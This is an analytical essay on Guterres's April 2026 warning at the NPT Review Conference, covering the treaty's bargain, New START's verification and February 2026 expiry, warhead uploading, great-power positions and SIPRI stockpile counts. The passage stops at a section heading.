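# The Decline of Nuclear Arms Control and Guterres's April 2026 Warning to the Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference

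## The speech and the treaty it was about

On 27 April 2026, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, told a conference in New York that arms control is dying. He was speaking on the first day of the eleventh review of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, move the world towards nuclear disarmament and share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Nearly every country belongs to it, and members meet about every five years to review how it is working.

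The UN published Guterres's short speech as *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference*. He began by recalling that children once learned to hide under their desks, that the arms race drove people to build fallout shelters, and that nuclear tests ruined environments and communities. He said a "collective amnesia" had since set in. He then turned to present dangers. Military spending had reached $2.7 trillion "last year", he said, thirteen times the world's development aid, and the number of nuclear warheads was rising for the first time in decades. Nuclear testing was "back on the table", and some governments, which he did not name, were openly considering nuclear weapons of their own.

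He then asked countries to keep their promises under the treaty without caveats, conditions, delays or excuses. He also asked them to lay the groundwork for the treaty to evolve, because artificial intelligence and quantum computing (machines that use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers) now compound the nuclear threat. The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026) recalled that at the previous review, in 2022, he had warned that humanity was one misunderstanding or miscalculation away from annihilation. In 2026 he talked more about unfulfilled commitments, thinning trust and eroding norms.

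The UN's own news service changed parts of the speech in shortening it. Lennon, in *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*, stated the claims about warheads, testing and spending as fact, without attributing them to Guterres. Lennon also changed "last year" to "2025" as the date for the $2.7 trillion figure. WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, noted that researchers in Stockholm had published a latest total of $2.887 trillion that same day. Lennon's first sentence says Guterres warned that the treaty must evolve to survive the age of AI. Guterres asked for the treaty to evolve and to grapple with new technologies, but he did not say that its survival depended on this. In the transcript, he links the treaty's erosion to unfulfilled commitments and declining trust, and he mentions AI later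 and briefly, as something that makes the nuclear threat worse. Lennon left out the line about arms control dying, the remark about governments considering nuclear weapons, and the demand that states keep their promises.

The UN's press summaries, collected on its page *11th NPT Review Conference*, contain a smaller slip. They describe humanity as "living" under the shadow of nuclear Armageddon, but Guterres used the past tense and was talking about the Cold War.

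### The bargain

The treaty has eleven articles, and the first six contain the deal. In Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the states with nuclear weapons promise not to give those weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them. In Article II, all other members promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires these non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts material from power stations and laboratories into weapons.

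In exchange, the non-nuclear states get two things. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits all members to negotiate on disarmament. Diplomats call non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use the treaty's three pillars. The treaty itself doesn't use the word "pillars", and some critics dislike it because it implies that the three carry equal weight, though the treaty's title mentions only non-proliferation.

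Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition, and the fixed date means no other state can. Nine states are nuclear-armed, meaning that they have the weapons, whatever their legal status. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and could join it now only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their arsenals. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The UN still includes it among the 191 parties, the figure Lennon gave in *Rising nuclear risks put global security pact to the test* (2026), though its status is disputed. (South Sudan is also outside the treaty but has no nuclear weapons.) The world's warheads that Guterres talked about therefore include some held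 by states that have made no promise under the treaty to reduce them.

When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty's text in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, including France and India, according to the list in the IAEA's bulletin that year. France and China did not join until 1992, so for more than two decades the treaty did not bind two of the five nuclear powers it recognised. Article X allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state must explain what those events are.

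Much of what worried Guterres falls outside the treaty's specific rules. No article caps the number of warheads, forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to test, or regulates how they command their own forces. The preamble mentions an earlier aim of ending all test explosions. It also repeats a phrase from the UN Charter about keeping peace with "the least diversion for armaments" of the world's resources, which gives some support to the complaint about military spending. But a preamble only states purposes, so anyone who objects to a growing arsenal has to rely on Article VI for an obligation.

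### Article VI

The article is one sentence long. Each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards three goals: stopping the nuclear arms race "at an early date", nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover other weapons. It sets no firmer timetable, no numerical targets, and no test of good faith. The duty applies to every member, though only five have nuclear weapons.

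The vagueness was deliberate, and Chatham House, the London institute, traced it to an unwillingness to make the duty not to acquire weapons conditional on specific disarmament steps. In 1996 the International Court of Justice read the obligation more strictly, finding unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament. The finding was an advisory opinion, which carries weight in legal argument but does not bind governments as a judgment would.

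In the days after Guterres spoke, governments argued over the meaning of Article VI, according to WILPF's record of the debate. The United States described it as a duty to negotiate in good faith on arms control. The United Kingdom promised to work on the conditions for disarmament "when the security circumstances allow". China wanted a step-by-step process that did not reduce any state's security. France said it was fully complying and mentioned an "upward adjustment" of its arsenal, which Russia called a violation. On the other side, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, called the modernisation of arsenals a clear breach, and the Arab Group objected to attempts to attach preconditions. Brazil's delegate said there was no such thing as "geopolitical determinism".

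The American reading fits only part of the sentence, because limits on weapons could help to end an arms race, but the sentence also names disarmament. The British position is harder to dismiss. Article VI contains no condition about security circumstances, but the preamble refers to easing international tension "in order to facilitate" the elimination of arsenals. A lawyer could reasonably take that to mean that easing tension helps to bring about disarmament, though this falls well short of permission to wait.

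When Guterres asked for promises kept "without conditions", he was taking a side in this quarrel. He was more explicit on 29 September 2026, when he called disarmament a binding legal obligation under the treaty and "not a favor", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026). Most members agree with him. Chatham House notes that some of the states that pressed hardest for disarmament during the NPT negotiations in the 1960s also had nuclear ambitions, but it still judged the sense of injustice about the bargain to be acute. BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear risk, argued after the 2026 conference that when reciprocity breaks down, the treaty keeps its legal force but loses political legitimacy.

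### How a review conference works

Article VIII provides for conferences to check whether the treaty's purposes "are being realised". It gives no guidance on what, if anything, the conferences should write down, as Hartwell and Spilman point out in *The False Binary* (2026). By custom, members try to agree on an outcome document that reviews the past five years and, since 1995, also sets out next steps.

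The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May under Do Hung Viet, Viet Nam's ambassador to the UN. After a general debate, the work goes to three committees: one on disarmament and on promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, one on safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and one on peaceful uses. According to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, an explainer from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, the committee chairs draft reports from the discussions, and the president draws on these to prepare the final document. The members then try to adopt it by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of any formal objection, which is less than unanimity because a state can dislike half the text and still not object.

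MP-IDSA describes decision-making by consensus as effectively a veto for every member, and in practice it is one, though the written rules allow a vote. Under the draft rules for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), delegates must first exhaust all efforts at consensus. If a matter of substance still comes to a vote, the president defers the vote for 48 hours. After that, two-thirds of those voting can adopt a decision, provided they include a majority of the states taking part. No review conference has adopted a decision this way. Ebo and Prizeman, who both work in the UN disarmament office, explain that if a nuclear-weapon state rejected the text, the others would have a disarmament document that this state would not carry out. Most governments think such an outcome would be politically weak.

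On the first day, the United States objected to Iran becoming one of the conference's 34 vice-presidents, citing Iran's nuclear programme. Elections need only a simple majority, and WILPF heard that the American delegation had wanted to force a vote. The objectors instead formally dissociated themselves from the decision and let it pass.

The treaty's review conferences have a poor record of producing outcome documents. Members adopted a full final document by consensus in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The 2015 conference broke down mainly over American opposition to a plan for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russian objections to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation. The 2026 conference also ended without agreement. Hartwell and Spilman think outcome documents are the wrong measure. In 1995 members failed to agree on a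 final declaration but extended the treaty indefinitely, which is probably the most important thing any review has done. In 2000 they agreed on a document that set out thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but in 2005 the American delegation would not accept those steps as a starting point.

### The speech as an argument

Without its rhetoric, the speech rests on six premises:

1. Arms control is dying.
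2. The number of nuclear warheads is rising for the first time in decades.
3. Nuclear testing is back on the table.
4. World military spending has soared, to $2.7 trillion in a year.
5. Some governments are openly considering acquiring nuclear weapons.
6. New technologies, including AI and quantum computing, compound the danger.

The first five support the request that states keep their promises. Guterres said this would involve reinforcing the norm against testing, strengthening IAEA safeguards, and agreeing on measures to prevent nuclear war. He did not specify which promises he meant. Brazil, Malaysia and many others include the pledges of 1995, 2000 and 2010 as well as the treaty text, and the American refusal in 2005 shows how important that difference can be.

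The premise about technology supports the request that the treaty evolve. Guterres wanted it to address the links between nuclear weapons and new technologies, ensure that humans never cede control over the weapons' use, and widen access to peaceful nuclear science. Understandably, he did not propose an amendment. Under Article VIII, a majority of all members must approve and then ratify any amendment, and each majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's board. In practice the treaty can evolve only through what review conferences agree, so the second request depends on consensus, which the conferences failed to reach in 2015 and 2022.

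Guterres also assumed, in a rhetorical question, that nuclear weapons make no one safer. The argument for disarmament depends on this premise, because someone could accept all six numbered claims and still conclude that so dangerous a decade is the wrong time to disarm. That is roughly the British and French governments' position. Members of NATO, the Western military alliance, go further and argue that American nuclear protection stops European countries from building bombs of their own. Indonesia's delegate answered that deterrence may be said to prevent war but "also sustains the conditions for its escalation". Counting warheads cannot settle this disagreement. Guterres has not softened his view. On 30 November 2026, in a video message reported in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), he urged all countries to ratify the separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons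 outright.

Two of the six listed premises are about quantities: military spending and warheads. Military spending can be added up from budgets, with some guesswork where governments are secretive. But the total covers every kind of force, so treating it as a sign of nuclear danger requires further argument. Warheads can also be counted, or at least estimated, but the trend may depend on whether the count includes retired weapons waiting for dismantlement. In September, by Xinhua's paraphrase, Guterres called it essential to maintain "the decades-old reduction in global arsenals", which is hard to reconcile with a total that is already rising unless the two statements refer to different counts.

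Guterres's claims about testing and acquisition can be partly checked. President Donald Trump has indicated that he intends to carry out new nuclear tests, so testing is on the table in at least that sense. Whether any country has actually resumed testing depends on the seismic evidence and on how a test is defined. If governments are "openly mulling" the bomb, there should be public statements to that effect, but a minister's aside is weaker evidence than a cabinet decision, and Guterres gave no examples of either.

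The other two claims are judgements. Guterres offered no incident or figure to support his claim about technology, which is causal and largely about the future. At least one hard fact supports his claim that arms control is dying. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Whether "dying" is the right word depends on what else counts as arms control and how much of it still works.

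## What arms control is, and how much of it is left

New START was the most familiar kind of arms control, a treaty that limited each side's weapons and let the other side check the numbers. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists whose 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* shaped the field, used the term more broadly for any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Their definition includes a hotline between two capitals, or a tacit understanding that neither side will build a certain weapon. It also allows the number of weapons to fall, stay the same or even rise.

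Disarmament means getting rid of weapons, and supporters of nuclear disarmament want none left. Arms control assumes that rivals will stay armed for now. Non-proliferation, as in the NPT, puts its main burden on states that don't have the bomb. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker could not accept. It requires no agreement, but arms control often supports it. Some disarmament campaigners distrust arms control for that reason, since a treaty that makes two arsenals stable also makes them easier to accept. In practice the categories overlap. A treaty under which both sides destroy a whole class of missiles is both arms control and partial disarmament.

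### The agreements before New START

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each of them two sites for interceptors, later cut to one. The negotiators reasoned that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to overcome them. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against smaller states such as North Korea, and Russian officials have complained about it ever since. The Soviet Union had once declared that such a withdrawal would justify leaving START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The withdrawal did less immediate damage than this suggested, because Russia stayed in START I and negotiated a further treaty.

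The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991, with inspectors watching. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. American officials also pointed out that China, which had never joined, had built up a large force of missiles in the banned range. They later made the same complaint about New START, which didn't limit China's weapons either.

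START I limited each side to 1,600 launchers and 6,000 long-range warheads, as counted under the treaty's own rules. The 2002 treaty (SORT) lowered the warhead limit to between 1,700 and 2,200 but, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2026), had no verification provisions. By 2009, the two governments could therefore check the lower limits only through START I, which was about to expire. They negotiated New START to solve this problem.

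How much these treaties achieved is debatable, but they probably mattered more for making cuts in nuclear weapons visible and hard to reverse than for causing them. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) credited them with allowing enormous reductions from the Cold War peaks. But the Soviet Union's collapse removed much of the reason for the weapons, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons by announcement rather than by treaty.

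### What New START limited, and how each side checked

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. From 2018 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, those that can reach the other country's homeland), 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association, the 800 limit was meant to prevent "break out", a sudden jump above the limits, which could happen if a country with hundreds of empty silos filled them in a crisis.

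The effect of a limit on warheads depends on how they are counted. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a given missile carried. New START instead counted the actual re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere) on each missile. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count.

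The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. It also left out shorter-range tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, acknowledged in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) that many people have complained about this omission.

To verify compliance, the two governments exchanged databases that gave the number, type and location of everything the treaty limited, and every missile and bomber had its own identifier. They then notified each other of changes. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites follow it. Each side also shared telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, from up to five tests a year.

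Inspectors could then check the declarations in person, at short notice, up to 18 times a year. Eight of those visits were for places that held only non-deployed systems. The other ten were for operational bases, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the vehicles to protect design secrets, but inspectors had to be able to count them. Even at one missile per visit, these inspections made cheating on a militarily significant scale risky. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors had spent all ten visits at missile bases, choosing missiles at random, they would have had about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one overloaded missile in a single year (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about 88 per cent over two.

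### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says Moscow allegedly refused to let inspectors back and stonewalled American attempts to discuss it. On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. According to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), his terms for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and the United Kingdom. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind.

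Only the promise to stay under the treaty's limits survived, and Russia seems to have more or less kept it. The State Department judged that Russia was not complying with the treaty, but found no large-scale activity above the limits. It assessed that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. President Donald Trump later described the treaty as "grossly violated". He was right about inspections and data, but his own government's published findings on the warhead limit were much milder.

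In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty's end, without verification, if Washington did the same. Trump told a reporter that it sounded "like a good idea to me", but sent no formal answer. In January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and suggested bringing in "a couple of other players", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend New START, which he called badly negotiated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026).

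The two governments may have reached a private arrangement. Axios reported overnight negotiations on continuing to observe the limits, though neither president had approved a deal. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither government published the text of any such agreement, and a six-month period starting in February would have ended in August.

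No binding treaty capped strategic nuclear weapons between 1977, when the 1972 agreement freezing missile launchers lapsed, and 1994, when START I took effect. FAS was therefore not quite right to describe New START's expiry as the first time since 1972 without such a cap. The 1972 agreement's successor, signed in 1979, never entered into force because the US Senate did not ratify it. The two governments still broadly kept to the expired or unratified limits by choice until 1986, so Putin's offer had a precedent. But the older agreements mainly limited launchers, which satellites can count, whereas New START's most important limit was on warheads, which are hidden inside the noses of missiles.

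### Adding warheads without building missiles

Both countries kept under 1,550 partly by flying missiles below capacity. They stored the spare warheads, and either side could now put them back, which specialists call uploading. The American land-based force gives the simplest case. It has 400 deployed missiles with one warhead each. By the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, about half of these could carry three. If the Air Force loaded those 200 fully and left the rest alone, the total would be 200 × 3 + 200 × 1 = 800 warheads. The force would have doubled without a single new missile. (Another 50 silos stand empty but usable, and filling them would probably take several years.)

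Missiles on American submarines carry four or five warheads on average and can carry eight. Filling every missile would add 800 to 900 warheads, but planners would dislike losing the option of smaller strikes, since each missile launches with all its warheads. FAS thinks adding 400 to 500 is more realistic. Its estimates for both countries are as follows.

| Force | United States: possible addition | Russia: possible addition |
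|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | about 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300, perhaps more later |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons available | hundreds |

Realistically, American missiles could take on 800 to 900 extra warheads, more than half the total the treaty allowed. If both countries loaded all their missiles and bombers to the maximum, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though FAS considers that highly unlikely. The submarines would have to take turns returning to port over many months, and the work on land-based missiles would compete for people and money with a modernisation programme that is already late.

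Bombers are the quickest to load, in days or weeks, but New START did little to prevent this. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so the United States could have loaded its bombers fully and stayed within the limits. The treaty's expiry therefore made a legal difference mainly for missiles. Uploading moves existing warheads from storage into service, so it could increase the danger without changing the total number of warheads in the world.

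SIPRI, the Stockholm institute whose estimates most governments and journalists use, expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Its researchers Kristensen and Korda noted in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the expiry also ended official treaty data on deployments, so the public will have to rely more on estimates to learn whether deployments are rising.

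Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's lapse on Washington's declared readiness to use its reserve capacity, in an interview with the state-run outlet Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank in Virginia, argued that uploading was a timely way to sustain deterrence because the roughly 1,660 strategic warheads then deployed probably could not cover the new Chinese targets. That figure is higher than the treaty's limit of 1,550 because outside estimates usually count the weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not.

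### Washington's case for including China

On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, explained the American position to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. He said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* quoted him as complaining that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations". He also cited Russian violations and flaws in the treaty's design. Two days earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told reporters that real arms control was impossible without China because its stockpile was large and growing fast.

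The strongest part of this case is that negotiators chose the limit of 1,550 warheads in 2010 with one large rival in mind. China is now expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear power, and SIPRI thinks it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. If American strategy requires enough warheads to hit Russian and Chinese nuclear forces at once, that limit becomes too low. This worry predates Trump's second term. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended a range of options for expanding American forces, and in 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the White House's senior arms control official under Joe Biden, said the country might need more deployed weapons within a few years.

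The number of Chinese missiles alone doesn't establish the case for a higher limit, which also depends on a view about what deters an attack. A government that aims at each enemy silo needs more warheads whenever the enemy builds more silos. If it only wants to be sure of devastating retaliation, it doesn't need more as long as enough of its own weapons would survive a first strike, and most American submarines at sea would.

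The case is also stronger for adding China than for dropping the limits on Russia. Putin's offer was for one year and did not bar talks with China. Accepting it would have delayed the United States little, since adding a significant number of warheads to American missiles would take many months. The best objection is that Moscow offered no inspections, and an unverified promise could have favoured whichever side was more willing to cheat. But without the offer there were still no inspections, and neither side had even promised to keep to the limits.

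### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry replied on the day New START expired that its forces were "by no means at the same level" as those of the United States and Russia, and that it would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being. China's traditional position goes further and requires those two countries to make deep cuts first.

The argument reached the treaty conference in New York that spring. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state, used his opening statement to criticise China's build-up. He argued that all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI, and that the United States had therefore proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. On 29 April Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, responded without naming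 the United States. He said the proposal was "in essence" an attempt by the state with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest in it. (Most estimates give Russia slightly more warheads than the United States.) Russia and China both urged Washington to accept Moscow's one-year offer.

Sun is right about proportion. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has in its military stockpile now. Nobody could expect China to accept the same percentage cut, and equal ceilings would encourage it to build up to them. But its small share is a weaker reason for refusing to declare how many weapons it has or to discuss where its expansion will stop. Chinese strategists also argue that secrecy helps a smaller force survive because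 an enemy doesn't know where everything is. That argument gets weaker as the force grows and moves into large silo fields visible in satellite pictures.

Washington, for its part, has not said what it would give China in return. FAS suggested giving up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield with weapons in space. This would revive the logic of 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on missile defence so that the other would have less reason to build missiles. Trump has shown little sign of wanting such a trade.

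On 21 May the United States, France and the United Kingdom jointly encouraged all five nuclear-weapon states to enter multilateral talks. This partly met Russia's old demand that the British and French take part. But the three said the talks should aim for mutual transparency and concrete measures to reduce risk, and they did not offer to limit their own arsenals.

### Talks on a successor by December 2026

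No negotiations on a successor to New START had begun by early December 2026. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States had no dialogue at all about one, and that Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The next day Guterres told a UN meeting that the two countries must negotiate a successor framework, Xinhua reported.

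The closest thing to a breakthrough was the meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way summit of its kind. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date and did not mention limits. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), their governments had reportedly been discussing a joint commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, but the presidents did not announce one.

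Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). On 20 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that a formal dialogue would start, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Five days later, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov sounded more hopeful, telling reporters that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's topics and might return to nuclear risks (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026).

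At Shenzhen, Xi repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually be banned and destroyed, but he left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would talk, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out. This omission may matter more than the declaration. It could be a signal, or the speech may just have been short. Trump's account that morning suggests that China still makes the demand in private. He told Fox News that the Chinese respond to his requests by asking whether he will cut 2,000 weapons, roughly half the American stockpile, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do.

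Disputes outside the nuclear field also hinder arms control. American and Soviet diplomats tried, with some success, to keep arms control separate from their other quarrels. Ryabkov has rejected this approach since at least 2023, and two days before New START expired he said that talks would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia as a whole. China held one arms control meeting with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American weapons for Taiwan. A successor treaty may therefore have to wait for a settlement in Ukraine, calmer relations over Taiwan, or both.

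### Is it dying?

Writers on the expiry disagree about what is left. bne IntelliNews, in *Trump shoots down Putin’s offer to restart missile control deal talks*, wrote that all the Cold War security infrastructure had now gone. FAS insisted that the future of arms control was "certainly not dead". Several working arrangements did not depend on New START and did not lapse with it:

- Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said when it suspended New START that it would continue to do this.
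- The two capitals have had a hotline since 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and since 1987 each has agreed to run a nuclear risk reduction centre to carry official notifications.
- Russia and China have their own agreement on launch notifications, which they extended in 2020 for ten years. China has no equivalent with the United States, though it gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.
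- India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January, under a pact not to attack them, and warn each other of ballistic missile tests.
- More than 140 countries subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary set of rules from 2002 on openness about missile programmes and launches. China is not one of them.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and regional treaties keep them out of Latin America, Africa and several other parts of the world.

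There are also voluntary restraints, of which the pauses on nuclear test explosions are the best known.

All of this is arms control by Schelling and Halperin's definition, and some of it may be worth more in a crisis than a ceiling on warheads, because an anxious officer could misread an unexpected launch. But most of these arrangements only help governments avoid misunderstanding each other. None of them stops Russia, the United States or China from deploying another thousand warheads, and hardly any gives outsiders a way to check. Guterres's word "dying" understated what had happened to binding limits on the largest arsenals, since the last of them had already ended in February.

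An informal limit could still revive that part of arms control without a treaty, but verification would be the weak point. Intelligence satellites and other remote sensors can monitor a good deal. The United States used such methods, with no inspectors in Russia, to find that Russia may briefly have exceeded 1,550 deployed warheads. FAS has proposed that governments agree to make launchers and bombers easier to count from space. It is much harder to count the warheads inside a missile that way, and uploading changes that number.

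## Is the number of nuclear warheads rising?

Putting stored warheads back on missiles, known as uploading, raises the number of deployed warheads but not the military stockpile or the total inventory. The total inventory includes every intact warhead, even retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile excludes retired warheads and covers those that armed forces could use, whether on missiles or in storage. Deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

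Guterres did not say which of these counts he meant. SIPRI estimates that between January 2025 and January 2026 the total inventory fell from 12,241 to 12,187, while the military stockpile rose from 9,614 to 9,745 and deployed warheads rose from 3,912 to 4,012. By these estimates, his claim is wrong about the total inventory but right about usable weapons.

The stockpile is a better measure of danger than the total inventory, which includes retired warheads that nobody can fire at short notice. Retired warheads still matter for disarmament, because a government can sometimes return them to service. Kristensen and Korda, who compile SIPRI's figures, think Britain will probably do this with some of its own.

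### One year's arithmetic

A new warhead adds one to both the stockpile and the total. When a government retires a warhead, the stockpile shrinks but the total stays the same, and the total falls only when somebody takes the warhead apart. In 2025 the number of retired warheads fell by 185 while the stockpile grew by 131, so the total fell by 54 (131 − 185 = −54). Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for each country:

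| Country | Stockpile, Jan 2025 | Stockpile, Jan 2026 | Retired, Jan 2025 | Retired, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,150 | 1,020 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,477 | 1,342 |
| China | 600 | 620 | – | – |
| France | 290 | 290 | not counted | 80 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | – | – |
| India | 180 | 190 | – | – |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – | – |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | – | – |
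| North Korea | 50 | 60 | – | – |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,627 | 2,442 |

Some of these changes come from how warheads were counted. The 80 retired French warheads are old submarine weapons, and France probably unloaded the last of them in late 2023, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). They existed in January 2025, but SIPRI did not include them in its table for that year. Without them, the total fell by 134 rather than 54, which is close to the fall of 144 in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual report from Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that supports the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

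The Russian figure matters more because Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 warheads added to the world's stockpile. Kristensen and Korda attribute this largely to their reassessment of how many warheads Russia assigns to its shorter-range forces. Some of the rise may be real, since they also took account of new and upgraded launchers. But if all 91 were a correction, the world's armed forces gained only about 40 usable warheads in 2025 (20 in China, 10 in India and 10 in North Korea), and the true increase is probably nearer to that than to 131.

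The rise in deployed warheads has the same weakness. Russia accounts for 78 of the additional 100, again mainly through reassessment. The other 22 are Chinese and Indian warheads that may sometimes be on missiles in peacetime, and Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to both figures. The "deployed" category is also an imprecise measure of readiness. Only 2,100 to 2,200 of the 4,012 deployed warheads are on high alert, ready for launch at short notice, while Russia's roughly 1,800 shorter-range warheads all count as stored, although some of the storage sites are close to the bases that would use them.

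### "For the first time in decades"

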